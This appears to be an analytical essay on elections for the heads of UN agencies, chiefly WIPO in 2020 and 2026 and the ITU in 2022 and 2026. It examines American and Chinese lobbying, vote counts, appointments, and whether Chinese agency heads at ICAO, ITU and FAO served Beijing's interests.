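Diplomats had expected a long day, with a separate round to eliminate each candidate, according to the AFP report in Business Recorder's *Singaporean Daren elected to take helm of global patent agency* (2020). The committee finished much sooner after two candidates withdrew. When it reconvened at 13:10, several delegations asked for time to consult. At 14:00 Ghana withdrew Edward Kwakwa, "in consultation" with the African Group. At about 15:00 Colombia withdrew Marco Alemán, saying it wanted to move the election forward. Another delegation then asked for a pause, and the committee opened the final ballot at 15:45. Tang beat Wang by 55 votes to 28.

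| Candidate | Nominated by | Result | Post under Tang from January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daren Tang | Singapore | 37 votes, then 55 | Director General (from October 2020) |
| Wang Binying | China | 19 votes, then 28 | Deputy director general |
| Edward Kwakwa | Ghana | Withdrew after the first ballot | Assistant director general |
| Marco Alemán | Colombia | Withdrew after the first ballot | Assistant director general |
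| Ivo Gagliuffi | Peru | Last in the first ballot | None |
| Saule Tlevlessova | Kazakhstan | Withdrew on 4 March, before the first ballot | None |
| Kenichiro Natsume | Japan | Withdrew on 14 February | Assistant director general |
| Adebambo Adewopo | Nigeria | Withdrew on 12 February | None |
| Dámaso Pardo | Argentina | Withdrew on 4 February | None |
| Jüri Seilenthal | Estonia | Withdrew on 22 January | None |

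### Where Tang's extra votes came from

Tang gained 18 votes between the two ballots and Wang gained nine, which accounts for all 27 votes that the other three candidates had held. The simplest explanation is that everyone who had voted for Tang or Wang did so again, and that the remaining governments preferred Tang by two to one. Tang needed only five of those 27 votes to reach a majority of 42, while Wang needed 23.

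The list of committee members allows a rough estimate of where the 27 votes came from. Nineteen members were African and 15 were from Latin America and the Caribbean. If these two regions supplied all 27 votes and nobody else changed sides, at least three African governments must have moved to Tang, because he gained 18 votes and Latin America and the Caribbean had only 15. However, governments elsewhere may have voted for Kwakwa or Alemán in the first round, which would weaken the inference.

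The result would also have been 55 to 28 if 18 of Wang's 19 supporters had switched to Tang and all 27 uncommitted governments had voted for Wang. That is implausible, but smaller movements in both directions are quite possible, and the published count would not show them.

WIPO protected ballot secrecy more strictly than FAO, which had let its result stand after a delegate displayed a ballot paper. Delegates marked their ballots behind a screen, the room's cameras pointed away from it, and the rules voided any vote that a delegate recorded digitally. The tellers read out the name on each ballot, counted the votes and watched staff destroy the papers on the podium. Governments could still announce how they had voted, but nobody can check those claims.

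The membership of the committee probably helped Tang. Its 83 members included the United States, 17 EU countries and eight others that usually side with Washington on such questions (Australia, Britain, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland). Together they made up 31 percent of the committee. In FAO, the United States, the same eight countries and all the EU countries make up less than a fifth of the members.

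If all 26 voted for Tang, the other 57 members split 29 to 28 in his favor. If any of the 26 voted for Wang, Tang's lead among the other 57 was wider. Andrew Bremberg, the US ambassador to the UN in Geneva, called the result an "overwhelming vote" for the protection of intellectual property and the independence of WIPO. Tang won by a large margin, but the contest may have been almost even outside the group of Washington's close partners.

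### The American campaign

The administration had appointed Mark Lambert, a State Department official, as special envoy to counter Chinese influence at the UN. Taipei Times (2020) called the WIPO race "a crucial battleground" in that effort. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said in February that Washington was following the vote "very, very closely".

At FAO the United States had set out its objections in an unsigned note to members, but this time officials voiced them publicly. Pompeo told reporters that China had "stolen hundreds of millions of dollars of intellectual property" from the United States, Quartz reported. John Bolton, who had left as national security adviser the previous September, tweeted that a Chinese victory would gravely threaten the ability to protect intellectual property. Ted Yoho, a Republican congressman, compared it to "hiring a thief to guard a bank".

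Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, wrote in the Financial Times that giving control of WIPO to "a representative of China" would be "a terrible mistake". On 3 March, the day before the vote, the Republican senators Todd Young and Tom Cotton and the Democratic senators Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen wrote to Pompeo supporting that position.

These remarks are all about the Chinese government's conduct, not anything Wang had done in a decade as deputy head of WIPO. That conduct was relevant to choosing a head only if she would have put Beijing's wishes ahead of her duties. The Americans had some grounds to fear this, because Wu Hongbo had admitted defending China's interests while he was a UN official. But their fear was still based on a judgement about Chinese officials in general, and Washington had not applied the same reasoning to its own nationals at the UN.

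The week before the vote, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian said Washington was pressing governments to abandon Wang "under the slogan of 'Anyone But Chinese'" and had tried to "threaten and blackmail" them by cutting aid. *Singaporean to head WIPO after politicized election* (Wang Cong, 2020), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted his remarks. China also said that governments faced losing loans from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, according to the South China Morning Post.

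The evidence for these threats is about as thin as the evidence that China bought Cameroon's withdrawal from the FAO race. The rival government made the accusation and named no country that was threatened. The United States is the largest shareholder in both banks but cannot cancel a loan alone, so a threat about loans would have been partly bluff. A threat to cut American aid would have been more credible, because Washington controls that aid. The heavy lobbying is not in dispute, and Magnier describes it in the South China Morning Post article *Singapore official will head UN intellectual property agency after beating China’s nominee*.

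### Why a Singaporean

In the 2019 FAO election, Qu's opponents had been divided between a French and a Georgian candidate. In the WIPO race, Estonia, the only EU member with a candidate, withdrew in January 2020, and Japan, which had a credible candidate, withdrew on 14 February. That left Tang as the only candidate from a rich country with close American ties. Japan's reasons do not appear in WIPO's minutes or on its election page. Whether or not Washington asked for the withdrawals, they spared Western governments a similar division.

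Tang was easy to defend on his merits. He had run Singapore's intellectual property office since 2015, had worked as a trade lawyer for his government, and had chaired WIPO's committee on copyright. He had a master's degree from Georgetown University in Washington. After the vote, Pompeo praised him as an advocate of intellectual property and of "transparency and institutional integrity".

In China IPR's *Daren Tang of Singapore Secures WIPO Nomination* (2020), Mark Cohen, an American lawyer who specializes in Chinese intellectual property law, gave other reasons for welcoming Tang. He hoped that Tang would bring Singapore's administrative discipline and the neutrality of much of its foreign policy to an agency with "so many years of controversy". Cohen also noted that Singapore had worked with China on joint projects. A government that did not want to offend the United States or China could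 vote for Tang more comfortably than for an American. The South Centre, an organization of developing countries, also welcomed his nomination.

Tang's victory therefore gave Washington what it wanted most, the defeat of the Chinese candidate, but he was not a candidate who would take its side afterwards. He told WIPO's members in 2026 that he had campaigned in 2020 to be a bridge "between East and West, North and South".

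### Wang's case

Wang was a strong candidate by the usual standards. She had worked at WIPO for nearly three decades, about ten years of them as a deputy director general, most recently in charge of trademarks and designs. Magnier described her as the front runner until shortly before the vote. The Diplomat's *Singapore Beats China in UN IP Leadership Contest* (2020) noted that she would have been the first woman to lead the agency.

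Wang had spent most of her working life in Geneva, so she resembled Zhao Houlin at the ITU more than Qu, and there was less reason to worry that she would take instructions from Beijing. But the Chinese government had nominated her and was campaigning for her, and Navarro reduced her to that when he called her "a representative of China."

Tove Graulund, a Danish consultant who had worked with WIPO, told Quartz that some governments had rejected Wang only because she represented the Chinese state. Graulund thought WIPO had made a lot of progress while Wang was a deputy. Her complaint is fair to Wang as an individual, but the governments that voted against Wang could answer that an agency head has more freedom than a deputy, and that Beijing would have had more reason to pressure her once she held the top post.

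Chinese officials in Geneva quickly accepted the result. Their delegation congratulated Tang in the committee on the day of the vote and promised continued support for WIPO, and the ambassador, Chen Xu, said the same to Reuters. Shan Xiaoguang, an intellectual property scholar in Shanghai, told Global Times that the United States had politicized the election, but also that the result was a reminder for China to improve its own system. China could hardly have boycotted WIPO without harming its own companies.

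### Whether a Chinese head could have reached patent secrets

Part of the American case was that a Chinese head would put unpublished inventions at risk. WIPO does hold unpublished patent applications, and a foreign company that saw one early could learn where a competitor's research was heading, start copying sooner, or file for improvements before the application became public. It could not patent the same invention, because the applicant's first filing at home has already fixed the date that decides who came first.

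The treaty forbids this. Article 30 bars WIPO from letting "any person or authority" see an application before publication unless the applicant agrees or WIPO is passing it to the patent offices that handle it. It contains no exception for the director general or for member governments. The director general does not need to read individual applications to run the agency.

A dishonest head could still try to get around the rule. The director general directs the staff, and could put a willing person in the right job or weaken the controls on who can open which files. Wend Wendland, a former WIPO director, notes in *WIPO's Director General for the Next Six Years Nominated* (2026) that a head's priorities and practices "pervade the Secretariat", although he was writing about management, not spying.

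Several things limit what such a head could take. WIPO keeps applications secret for only a short period. American law requires a licence before anyone files abroad for an invention made in the United States, and the government can order an applicant to keep a sensitive invention secret. The most important military inventions should therefore never reach Geneva. Nor does the know-how that companies choose not to patent, which is a large part of what Washington accuses China of stealing.

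The director general also has to work through other people. WIPO's deputies need the Coordination Committee's approval, and Tang has twice chosen an American to run the patents sector. Wang might have chosen someone else, but the committee could have refused. A government that wanted the files could recruit a technician or break into the computers without having one of its nationals in charge. If a theft were discovered, applicants could go back to filing country by country. WIPO would then lose their fees, and Chinese companies would lose a service that they use more than companies from any other country.

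The risk was therefore real but small, and a Chinese head would have added less to it than the comparison with a bank robber implies. The American argument about influence was stronger, and it did not depend on theft. Wendland writes that the director general formally carries out the General Assembly's instructions but in practice "can be highly influential" over the agency's priorities. In 2020 WIPO had begun preliminary talks on whether a machine could count as an inventor, and the United States and China both had large commercial interests in the answer. A director general could favour one answer by choosing staff, studies and meetings.

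### The deputies

WIPO's full membership confirmed Tang in May 2020 by written procedure, because the pandemic prevented a meeting, and he took office on 1 October. In December he presented his senior team to the Coordination Committee. Lisa Jorgenson of the United States became deputy director general for patents and technology, and Wang remained the deputy for trademarks and designs. The other two deputy posts went to nationals of France and Indonesia.

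Tang appointed three more of his former rivals, Natsume, Kwakwa and Alemán, as assistant directors general, one level lower. Kwakwa and Alemán had withdrawn between the two ballots, when their supporters' votes mattered most. Their appointments would fit a promise made to induce them to withdraw, but a new head also needs experienced people from several regions, and Alemán had worked at WIPO for over twenty years. Wang, who stayed in the race to the end, received a higher post than either of them. WIPO's account of the vote records no offer from Tang or anyone else.

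All eight terms ended with Tang's first term on 30 September 2026. For his second term, he again proposed an American for patents (Laura Peter, a former deputy head of the US patent office) and a Chinese national for trademarks and designs (Shen Changyu). *WIPO Director General Announces Leadership Appointments for 2026* (2026) lists Shen's previous post as commissioner of China's intellectual property administration, which he had led since 2013. China had thus replaced a career WIPO official with the head of its own national office, under a director general whom the United States had helped to elect.

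Other governments complained about how the posts were shared out. In July 2026 Brazil told the Coordination Committee that "certain nationalities are being treated as captive owners" of them, according to WIPO's *Draft Report* (2026). Argentina said Tang had not explained his choices well enough for the committee to judge them. Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, objected in *WIPO* (2026) that rich countries held too many of the posts. Brazil said it would not block the list. China supported all of it and called the selection the director general's prerogative.

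The arrangement gives both powers a reason to accept a head from a third country, because each has a national running an important service one level below, whoever holds the top post. Brazil's complaint reflects the disadvantage to other countries, which cannot have the deputy posts that go to the same few.

### The reappointment of 2026

When Tang's first term neared its end, only one other government, Haiti's, nominated a candidate, the lawyer Johanny Stanley Joseph. The Coordination Committee voted in secret on 12 February 2026, and Tang won by 81 votes to two. The Star's *Chief of UN intellectual property agency wins re-election* (2026) reported that he had won despite criticism of some of his policies, at a time when much of the UN was short of money and Washington was leaving other agencies.

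The margin means that most of the governments that preferred Wang in 2020 must have supported Tang this time, unless the committee's membership had changed a great deal. China's ambassador, one of the committee's two vice-chairs, helped organize the vote. On 21 April the full membership appointed Tang by acclamation for a term ending on 30 September 2032, according to WIPO's *Draft General Report* (2026).

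Several governments praised two treaties that members concluded in 2024, one on designs and one on genetic resources and traditional knowledge. Tang called them "mini-miracles" and credited the members. He also said WIPO had doubled its financial reserves during his first term. It is easy for governments to re-elect an incumbent who delivers agreements and costs them little, and the 2020 contest does not show how the two powers would have behaved if Tang had been weaker.

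Tang has good relations with Beijing. In early November 2026 he attended a copyright forum in Dunhuang, in north-west China, which WIPO organized with China's copyright authority. He told journalists there that China could be an example of how to combine culture with the digital economy, according to China Economic Net's *WIPO chief* (2026). Two days later Premier Li Qiang received him in Beijing. People's Daily Online's *Chinese premier meets director general of WIPO* (2026) reported that Li asked for better services for Chinese users, and that Tang said WIPO was willing to promote cooperation under the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme.

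These accounts come from Chinese state media, which have an incentive to report a UN official's praise, and the head of an agency that depends on filing fees would be expected to flatter its biggest customer. But in 2020 Courtney Fung, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong, told Quartz that China was pressing UN agencies to endorse the Belt and Road. China got that endorsement at WIPO from the candidate Washington had backed to keep a Chinese national out of the post.

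## The ITU election of 2022, in which an American beat a Russian to succeed a Chinese head

China had no candidate for secretary-general in the ITU's 2022 election, though commentators often count the result as an American victory over China. Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the United States beat her only opponent, Rashid Ismailov of Russia, by 139 votes to 25. 6GWorld's *Elections completed for ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* describes Ismailov as a former deputy minister of communications. Bogdan-Martin succeeded Zhao Houlin of China, who had served the two terms that the ITU allows.

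### Why the race still looked like a contest with China

Zhao had won the post twice without an opponent, with 152 of 156 votes in Busan in 2014 and 176 of 178 in Dubai in 2018. One-candidate elections were normal at the ITU. Before 2022, the last contested election for the post was in 2006, when Hamadoun Touré of Mali beat a German by 95 votes to 60. The United States therefore never ran a candidate against Zhao, even in 2018, after its trade war with China had begun. At the 2018 conference, however, the members elected Bogdan-Martin director of the ITU's development bureau, which put her in a good position to seek the top post four years later.

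By 2022 Washington cared more about who ran the ITU, largely because of a dispute over who should set the rules of the internet. Most of the internet's technical standards come from the Internet Engineering Task Force, where engineers take part as individuals, and a non-profit corporation, ICANN, coordinates names and addresses. Governments have a voice in this system, which its supporters call the multi-stakeholder model, but they do not control it. Only governments vote at the ITU, so moving decisions there would give governments, including those that censor the internet, more power over it.

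In 2019 Huawei, state-owned Chinese telecommunications companies and China's industry ministry proposed that the ITU work on a successor to the internet's basic protocol, the rules computers use to address and pass on data. They called it New IP and argued that the existing protocol would not cope with future uses such as holographic calls and remote surgery. American and European critics thought the design would make it easier for a state to track users and cut them off. Huawei denied any such purpose. The ITU did not adopt New IP, but because the proposal came while a Chinese national led the agency, it drew attention to who would succeed him.

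In a joint statement in June 2021, Beijing and Moscow called for the ITU to have a larger role in governing the internet and for their two countries to have more representation in its governing bodies. In February 2022, three weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, they again claimed a sovereign right to regulate their national parts of the internet and said they wanted the ITU more involved. Ismailov would have suited these aims about as well as a Chinese candidate, so governments that disliked those aims had reason to see his candidacy as serving China's interests, whether or not China had any part in it.

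The secretary-general could have given either side only limited help. Members write ITU standards in study groups, and a separately elected director runs the bureau that supports those groups. A sympathetic secretary-general could have given a proposal such as New IP attention, money and a place at conferences, but could not have adopted it alone.

### The campaign

Bogdan-Martin had worked at the ITU for 28 years and campaigned on that experience. President Joe Biden and leading members of both parties in Congress endorsed her, and the leaders of the House commerce committee had backed her as early as May. Communications Daily's *American Bogdan-Martin Elected as First Woman to Lead ITU* quotes Geoffrey Starks of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, calling the resources the government had put into the race "truly impressive".

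The American campaign did not openly criticize Russia over the war, according to The Record's *US candidate defeats Russian rival to head UN tech agency* (2022). In the FAO and WIPO races, Washington had told governments whom to reject, but in 2022 it had a candidate of its own who was easy to recommend.

Ismailov's campaign was deliberately bland as well, until the last days. The Romanian embassy in Moscow withdrew the visas of 14 members of the Russian delegation, calling them a threat to national security. More than half of the delegation could still travel to Bucharest and hold the usual reception. But a week before the vote, Maria Zakharova, the Russian Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman, blamed a conspiracy led by Washington and accused Bogdan-Martin of being ready to push Western interests at other countries' expense. The Record suggested that the outburst might have cost Ismailov votes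 because it implied that Moscow saw the post as a political prize.

American, British and Russian officials all presented the race as a choice between two ideas of internet governance. Simon Manley, Britain's ambassador in Geneva, said it was "not about the U.S. v Russia". That is hard to reconcile with his other remark that it was the wrong time to elect Russians to top positions, while their government was flouting the UN Charter.

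### The result and the required majority

ITU (2022) recorded 172 member states as present and voting and gave the required majority as 83. That is less than half of 172 because blank and invalid ballots do not count under ITU rules, as its guide to the elections explains. The two candidates received 164 votes between them, which makes 83 the smallest majority, so the other eight governments must have cast blank or invalid ballots.

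Bogdan-Martin won 85 percent of the valid votes, compared with 57 percent for Qu at FAO in 2019 and 66 percent for Tang in the final ballot at WIPO. Communications Daily reported that industry officials had expected Bogdan-Martin to win but were surprised by the size of her victory. Rob Frieden, a telecommunications scholar at Penn State University, thought she had "beat the odds", since the growing politicization of the ITU had made developing countries more likely to vote as a bloc.

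### Explaining the margin

The war in Ukraine is the most obvious explanation. Seven months earlier, 141 governments had voted in the UN General Assembly to condemn the invasion, with five against and 35 abstaining. Bogdan-Martin won almost as many votes, 139, but the ballot was secret, so it is not known whether they came from the same governments. Robert Collett, a former British diplomat, counted about 30 countries that persistently vote with Russia at the UN, and Ismailov got fewer votes than that.

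However, many governments that did not vote for Ismailov were still willing to vote for Russia. According to the full results that ITU published, Russia received 73 votes for a seat on the ITU Council later in the same conference, so at least 48 governments must have voted for Russia but not for Ismailov. Russia's candidate for the Radio Regulations Board received 57 votes. Neither total was enough for a seat.

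These elections worked differently because a government could vote for as many candidates in a region as there were seats. Eastern Europe and northern Asia had five seats, and the totals are consistent with about 168 governments using all five votes. Seven countries were competing, so a government could use all its votes without supporting Russia or its ally Belarus. The 73 governments that voted for Russia, seven months into the war, did so deliberately.

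The war therefore explains part of the margin but probably not all of it. Some governments may have accepted Russia as one Council member among 48 while refusing to let a Russian run the agency. Others may have thought Bogdan-Martin was the better candidate.

There were good reasons to think so. Emily Taylor of Chatham House called her "a known quantity, a deeply-respected career ITU person". Anthony Rutkowski, the specialist who had described the ITU as a federation, compared the vote with that of 1959, when another American, Gerald Gross, was elected head. He said that both had spent years in senior elected posts at the agency, and that both ran when Russia was something of a pariah there. Because both elections combined an experienced American candidate with an unpopular Russia, the comparison cannot show which factor mattered more.

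Other ITU officials with the same kind of experience lost their races. Chaesub Lee of South Korea, then director of the standardization bureau, lost the 2022 race for deputy secretary-general to Tomas Lamanauskas of Lithuania by 105 votes to 59. Stephen Bereaux of the Bahamas had run the ITU's regional offices since 2020, according to ITU's papers for his later candidacy. He lost the final round for development director in 2022 and the race for deputy secretary-general in 2026. Wang Binying had also lost, despite three decades at WIPO. A career inside an agency seems to make a candidate acceptable to many governments without ensuring a majority.

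The effect of American campaigning is harder to assess, because Washington lobbied hard in all three races. It lost at FAO, where it started late and had no strong candidate, and won at WIPO and the ITU. The lobbying may have helped bring out votes in Bucharest, but no published evidence shows that any government changed its vote because of it.

The vote is also weak evidence of opinion on internet governance. In 2012, 89 governments signed a revised ITU treaty on telecommunications that the United States and many of its allies rejected, partly because they feared it would open the way to more government control of the internet. If all 89 had voted in 2022 for Ismailov, whose position was closer to the signatories', he would have won. The Record asked whether the result expressed growing support for the multi-stakeholder approach "or simply an aversion to Russia". The 2012 signatures and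 the Council vote point to a mixture of aversion to Russia and regard for Bogdan-Martin. Without the war she would probably still have been the favourite, but by a smaller margin.

### The other posts, and what China did in 2022

The ITU's members elect five senior officials, not just the head. China had no candidate for any of the five posts in 2022.

| Post | Elected in 2022 | Elected in 2026 |
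|---|---|---|
| Secretary-general | Doreen Bogdan-Martin, United States (139 to 25) | Doreen Bogdan-Martin (unopposed, 164 of 173 votes) |
| Deputy secretary-general | Tomas Lamanauskas, Lithuania (105, against 59 and 12) | Adel Darwish, Bahrain (90 votes, after several rounds) |
| Director, radiocommunication | Mario Maniewicz, Uruguay (unopposed, 174) | Eric Fournier, France |
| Director, standardization | Seizo Onoe, Japan (93, against 65 and 21) | Seizo Onoe |
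| Director, development | Cosmas Zavazava, Zimbabwe (101 to 63 in the third round) | Nele Leosk, Estonia |

For the dispute over internet standards, the standardization post mattered at least as much as that of secretary-general, and the race for it was much closer. Onoe needed 90 of the 179 votes and got 93. Bilel Jamoussi of Tunisia was not far behind, and a German candidate took 21. If four of Onoe's supporters had voted for the German instead, the members would have had to vote again. Few people outside the industry paid attention to this race, which suggests that the secretary-general's nationality attracted more interest than the powers of that post justified.

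China did stand for the ITU's two smaller bodies. It kept its seat on the Council with 135 votes, the lowest total among the 13 countries that won seats for Asia and Australasia. Its candidate for the Radio Regulations Board, Cheng Jianjun, took the last of the region's three seats with 123 votes, seven more than the Indonesian who finished next. China easily won majorities, but it got fewer votes than most of its neighbours on the same ballots.

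China's vote for secretary-general is not public. It may have voted for Ismailov, in keeping with the joint statements, or for Bogdan-Martin, or cast one of the eight blank or invalid ballots. Neither The Record nor Communications Daily mentions Chinese lobbying for Ismailov. Zhao called the result "a new beginning for ITU" on Twitter, but an outgoing head would be expected to congratulate his successor, and he was not speaking for Beijing.

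It is also not known why China nominated no one to succeed him. It would have been hard to persuade other governments to accept a third consecutive term for a Chinese national, particularly after China's defeat at WIPO. China may also have judged that a Russian head would serve its aims with fewer drawbacks, or that contesting the post was not worth the effort.

Frieden warned after the vote that losing the post might push Chinese delegates towards confrontation, and that they might block American initiatives in retaliation for the FCC's decisions to bar Chinese carriers and equipment from the American market. China did not, at least, oppose Bogdan-Martin at the next election.

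### Doha, November 2026

The members re-elected Bogdan-Martin in Doha on 12 November 2026. She was the only candidate and received 164 of the 173 votes cast, according to an ITU press release that Business News This Week (2026) reproduced. The ballot was again secret, so it is not known which nine governments did not vote for her.

Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed* describes Bogdan-Martin as the United States' candidate. American support had not been certain, since she had been the Biden administration's candidate in 2022 and the Trump administration had asked the International Labour Organization to replace its deputy head, a former Biden adviser. But the ITU is one of the agencies in which Trump's officials want more influence, and replacing a popular incumbent would have put an American-held post at risk.

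The State Department issued a statement welcoming Bogdan-Martin's re-election. Drawing on it, Alexander (2026), in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, credits her with mobilizing billions of dollars in commitments to extend internet access. Fiona Alexander, a former American official who managed the end of the US government's contract with ICANN, wrote the article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank. She thinks Europe and the Trump administration still cooperate at the ITU despite their quarrels elsewhere.

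Darwish ran for deputy secretary-general against Carlos Baigorri of Brazil and Bereaux of the Bahamas. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reported that nobody won a majority in two ballots on 12 November, so voting continued the next day. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk reported that Darwish won with 90 votes. If about as many governments voted as in the election for secretary-general, he cleared a majority by only a few votes. None of the three candidates was American, Chinese or Russian. The race showed that members were willing to contest a post, although nobody contested the one held by an American.

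Bogdan-Martin's incumbency does not fully explain this, since Zavazava was also seeking a second term and lost the development bureau to Leosk, which Alexander called a stunning upset. China and Russia may have decided that they could not win, just as Western governments had decided not to oppose Qu at FAO in 2023.

Alexander argues that the elections left democracies leading the ITU. Four of the five posts did go to candidates from democracies, but the deputy is from Bahrain, a monarchy in which the king holds most of the power. She also thinks that open battles over internet governance are fading, and gives much of the credit to Washington's decision to let the ICANN contract expire. She has a personal stake in that argument, and the contract ended in 2016, three years before the New IP proposal, so its expiry cannot have settled the dispute by itself. Still, China's decision not to contest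 the top post fits her view that the dispute has cooled.

Russia again sought seats on the Council and the Radio Regulations Board and again failed. EconoTimes' *Russia Fails to Win ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board Seats* (2026) reports that Russia received 72 votes for the Council and its Board candidate, Nikolay Varlamov, received 58, almost exactly the same totals as in 2022, after four more years of war.

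China ran for seats on the same two bodies, the Council and the Board, and won both. Xinhua reported both wins but mentioned no Chinese candidacy for a senior official's post, and no Chinese candidate ran for secretary-general or deputy secretary-general. The only Chinese candidacy the ITU had published by 20 March, in its *PP Meeting Documents*, was Cheng's for the Board.

These seats bring influence that the secretary-general does not have. The Council oversees the ITU's policies and finances between conferences. The Board's 12 members approve the detailed rules for applying the radio treaty and hear appeals when governments dispute the use of frequencies or satellite orbits. Cheng is now vice-chair and will become chair in 2027 under the Board's rules, according to Xinhua, which presented this as recognition of Chinese experts' impartiality. The United States had no member on the Board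 after the 2022 election but won a seat in Doha for Jennifer Warren. She will join the Board under Cheng while American and Chinese companies are launching thousands of satellites that need the same frequencies and orbits.

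## What difference a head's nationality has made in office

Washington opposed the Chinese candidates at FAO and WIPO on the assumption that a Chinese head would serve Beijing. Daniel Runde, an American who wants Washington to compete harder for UN posts, wrote in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune (2024) that Chinese appointees "take direct guidance from Beijing". Public complaints about the conduct of Liu Fang at ICAO, Zhao Houlin at the ITU and Qu Dongyu at FAO make it possible to check this claim. A decision that pleased Beijing is weak evidence by itself, because Beijing often wants what many other members want. The evidence is stronger if a head of another nationality would probably have decided differently.

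### The intrusion at ICAO

In November 2016 hackers broke into ICAO's computers. Lockheed Martin, an American defence contractor, warned the agency that someone was using its servers to spread malware to governments and airlines, according to the South China Morning Post's *UN aviation agency ICAO was ‘hacked by Chinese group’*. Canada's public broadcaster, CBC/Radio-Canada, obtained internal documents and reported in 2019 that ICAO had concealed the intrusion for months. According to the documents, the most likely intruder was Emissary Panda, an espionage group with ties to the Chinese government.

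Four members of ICAO's technology team had tried to hide evidence of their own incompetence. Confidential sources told the broadcaster that, after the hack, Liu rejected internal recommendations to investigate them and their boss, James Wan. All of them still worked at ICAO when the story appeared, according to Security Affairs' *Only now we known that International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) was hacked*. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Chinese state-affiliated hackers infiltrate UN civil aviation body’s servers* mentions Liu's earlier career in the Chinese government and accuses ICAO of obstructing investigations.

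ICAO replied that the broadcaster had "greatly exaggerated" how serious the malware was and that it knew of no serious consequences for outside partners. According to SecurityWeek, ICAO also said its data could not endanger the public because it only sets standards and operates nothing in aviation. This reply addresses the damage but does not explain why Liu would have refused an investigation.

The wish to protect the agency's reputation, or her own, would be enough to explain her decision, and no published document shows that Beijing asked her for anything. But she had a conflict of interest, because an investigation might have led to hackers working for the government that had employed her for two decades. She could have avoided the conflict by leaving the decision to ICAO's Council or an outside investigator.

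### Taiwan's exclusion

Taiwan manages busy airspace but has been outside ICAO since 1971, when the People's Republic took over China's place in the UN system. In 2013 the president of ICAO's Council invited Taiwanese officials to the agency's Assembly as his guests, with Beijing's consent. At the next Assembly, in 2016, Liu was secretary-general and Taiwan received no invitation.

Critics saw a connection, but Taiwan had elected a new president, Tsai Ing-wen, earlier that year, and Beijing had broken off official contact with her government. Taiwan's treatment at the World Health Organization suggests that this mattered more than Liu's nationality. Margaret Chan of Hong Kong, who won the WHO's top post in 2006, was the first Chinese national to lead a specialized agency, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Countering China's U.N. Influence*. Taiwan attended the WHO's assembly as an observer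 every year from 2009 to 2016, all under Chan. It lost its invitation in 2017, after Beijing's break with Tsai's government.

Another episode is harder to attribute to the member states. In January 2020, as the coronavirus spread, ICAO staff used the agency's Twitter account to block researchers and others who criticized Taiwan's exclusion. ICAO defended the blocking as keeping irrelevant and offensive material off its account, and the State Department protested. Liu directed the staff and was responsible for the blocking, though it is unknown whether she ordered it.

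### Zhao on Huawei and the Belt and Road

In April 2019 the United States was urging its allies to keep the Chinese company Huawei out of their 5G mobile networks, and Australia had already banned it. Zhao told reporters in Geneva that politics and trade seemed to be behind the concerns. "Up to now there is no proof so far," he said (Miles 2019, *Huawei a victim of politics, not evidence, says ITU chief*). He also wanted Huawei to have "equal opportunities to bid for business" (Engadget 2019, *UN says US fears over Huawei's 5G are politically motivated*). But he added that governments should charge Huawei if they found anything wrong with its equipment, Mobile World Live reported.

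Zhao's remark about proof was defensible. Washington's case rested mostly on what Chinese law could force Huawei to do in the future. About a week before he spoke, British officials who examined Huawei's products had reported serious security defects but did not attribute them to the Chinese state. Many governments were still buying Huawei's equipment.

As head of a UN agency, Zhao was still unwise to defend Huawei, a company from his own country, against the policy of a large member. He could have said that the ITU took no position. But he also had a reason unconnected with his nationality. Huawei belongs to the ITU and contributes to its standards work, and any secretary-general would want to keep such a company involved, so his words alone don't show whether his nationality influenced him.

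Zhao's support for the Belt and Road is weaker evidence that his nationality mattered. He praised it as a way to extend networks to poorer countries, and at a 2017 forum in Beijing the ITU and China's industry ministry signed a letter of intent to cooperate on it. But China also signed Belt and Road documents there with UNICEF, then headed by an American, and with WIPO, then headed by an Australian. Daren Tang, the Singaporean whom Washington backed at WIPO, also promised cooperation in 2026, according to Chinese state media. The Diplomat described China's efforts to bring the UN into the programme as mostly advertising and lobbying, and reported that UN bodies quietly scaled some of them back when Western governments objected.

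### Appointments and oversight at FAO

Qu has faced more complaints than Liu or Zhao, partly because an FAO head has wide powers over staff and programmes. DW, reporting on an investigation by German public broadcasters, said he restructured the organization after taking office and appointed Chinese directors to central parts of it. Max-Otto Baumann of the German Institute of Development and Sustainability, who wrote The Diplomat's article and a later commentary for Welthungerhilfe, also wrote that Chinese nationals held a disproportionate number of the senior posts connected with Qu's priorities, including those dealing with data, though he gave no count.

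Qu was not the first head of FAO to favour his compatriots. His predecessor, Graziano da Silva, promoted Brazil's Zero Hunger programme there and brought in Brazilian experts. The more serious allegation is that Qu takes directions from Beijing. A former UN official told Politico Europe that Qu probably checked every decision with Beijing, and diplomats in Rome thought it rather likely that he coordinated closely with the Chinese embassy. Baumann reported this but was unsure how far it went beyond bad practice elsewhere in the UN. These are the opinions of people who dealt with Qu, and none of them has produced an instruction from Beijing.

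The dispute over an outside inspection is better documented. The Joint Inspection Unit, which audits bodies across the UN, had not reviewed FAO's management in two decades. Qu agreed to a review in early 2020. The pandemic delayed it, and the inspectors then said they wanted to concentrate on his reforms. He asked them to wait until 2024, after the next election. They suspended the inspection, which had already begun, and reported him to the UN General Assembly. FAO answered that, because of the delay, the review could no longer serve its purpose of providing an independent view at the start of a transition. The FAO Council responded by requesting a written commitment to reschedule it.

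The refusal was poor conduct, and Baumann called it unprecedented. However, the most obvious motive is that a critical report might have damaged Qu's chances of re-election in 2023, and an incumbent from any country could have had the same concern.

The same applies to a late-2024 proposal to lengthen the director-general's term from four years to five, starting with Qu's current one. Runde presented it as a Chinese attempt to hold the post until 2029, although a five-year term from 2023 would have ended in 2028. Governments are now campaigning for candidates to succeed Qu in 2027, so he did not get the extra year.

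### FAO's programmes

Qu's main programme, the Hand-in-Hand Initiative, uses maps and economic data to identify poor farming regions and match them with investors. Critics see it as support for the Belt and Road. Baumann thought projects in Panama, Laos and São Tomé and Príncipe had fairly direct links to Chinese interests, but FAO published too little for him to establish whether China benefited more than other members.

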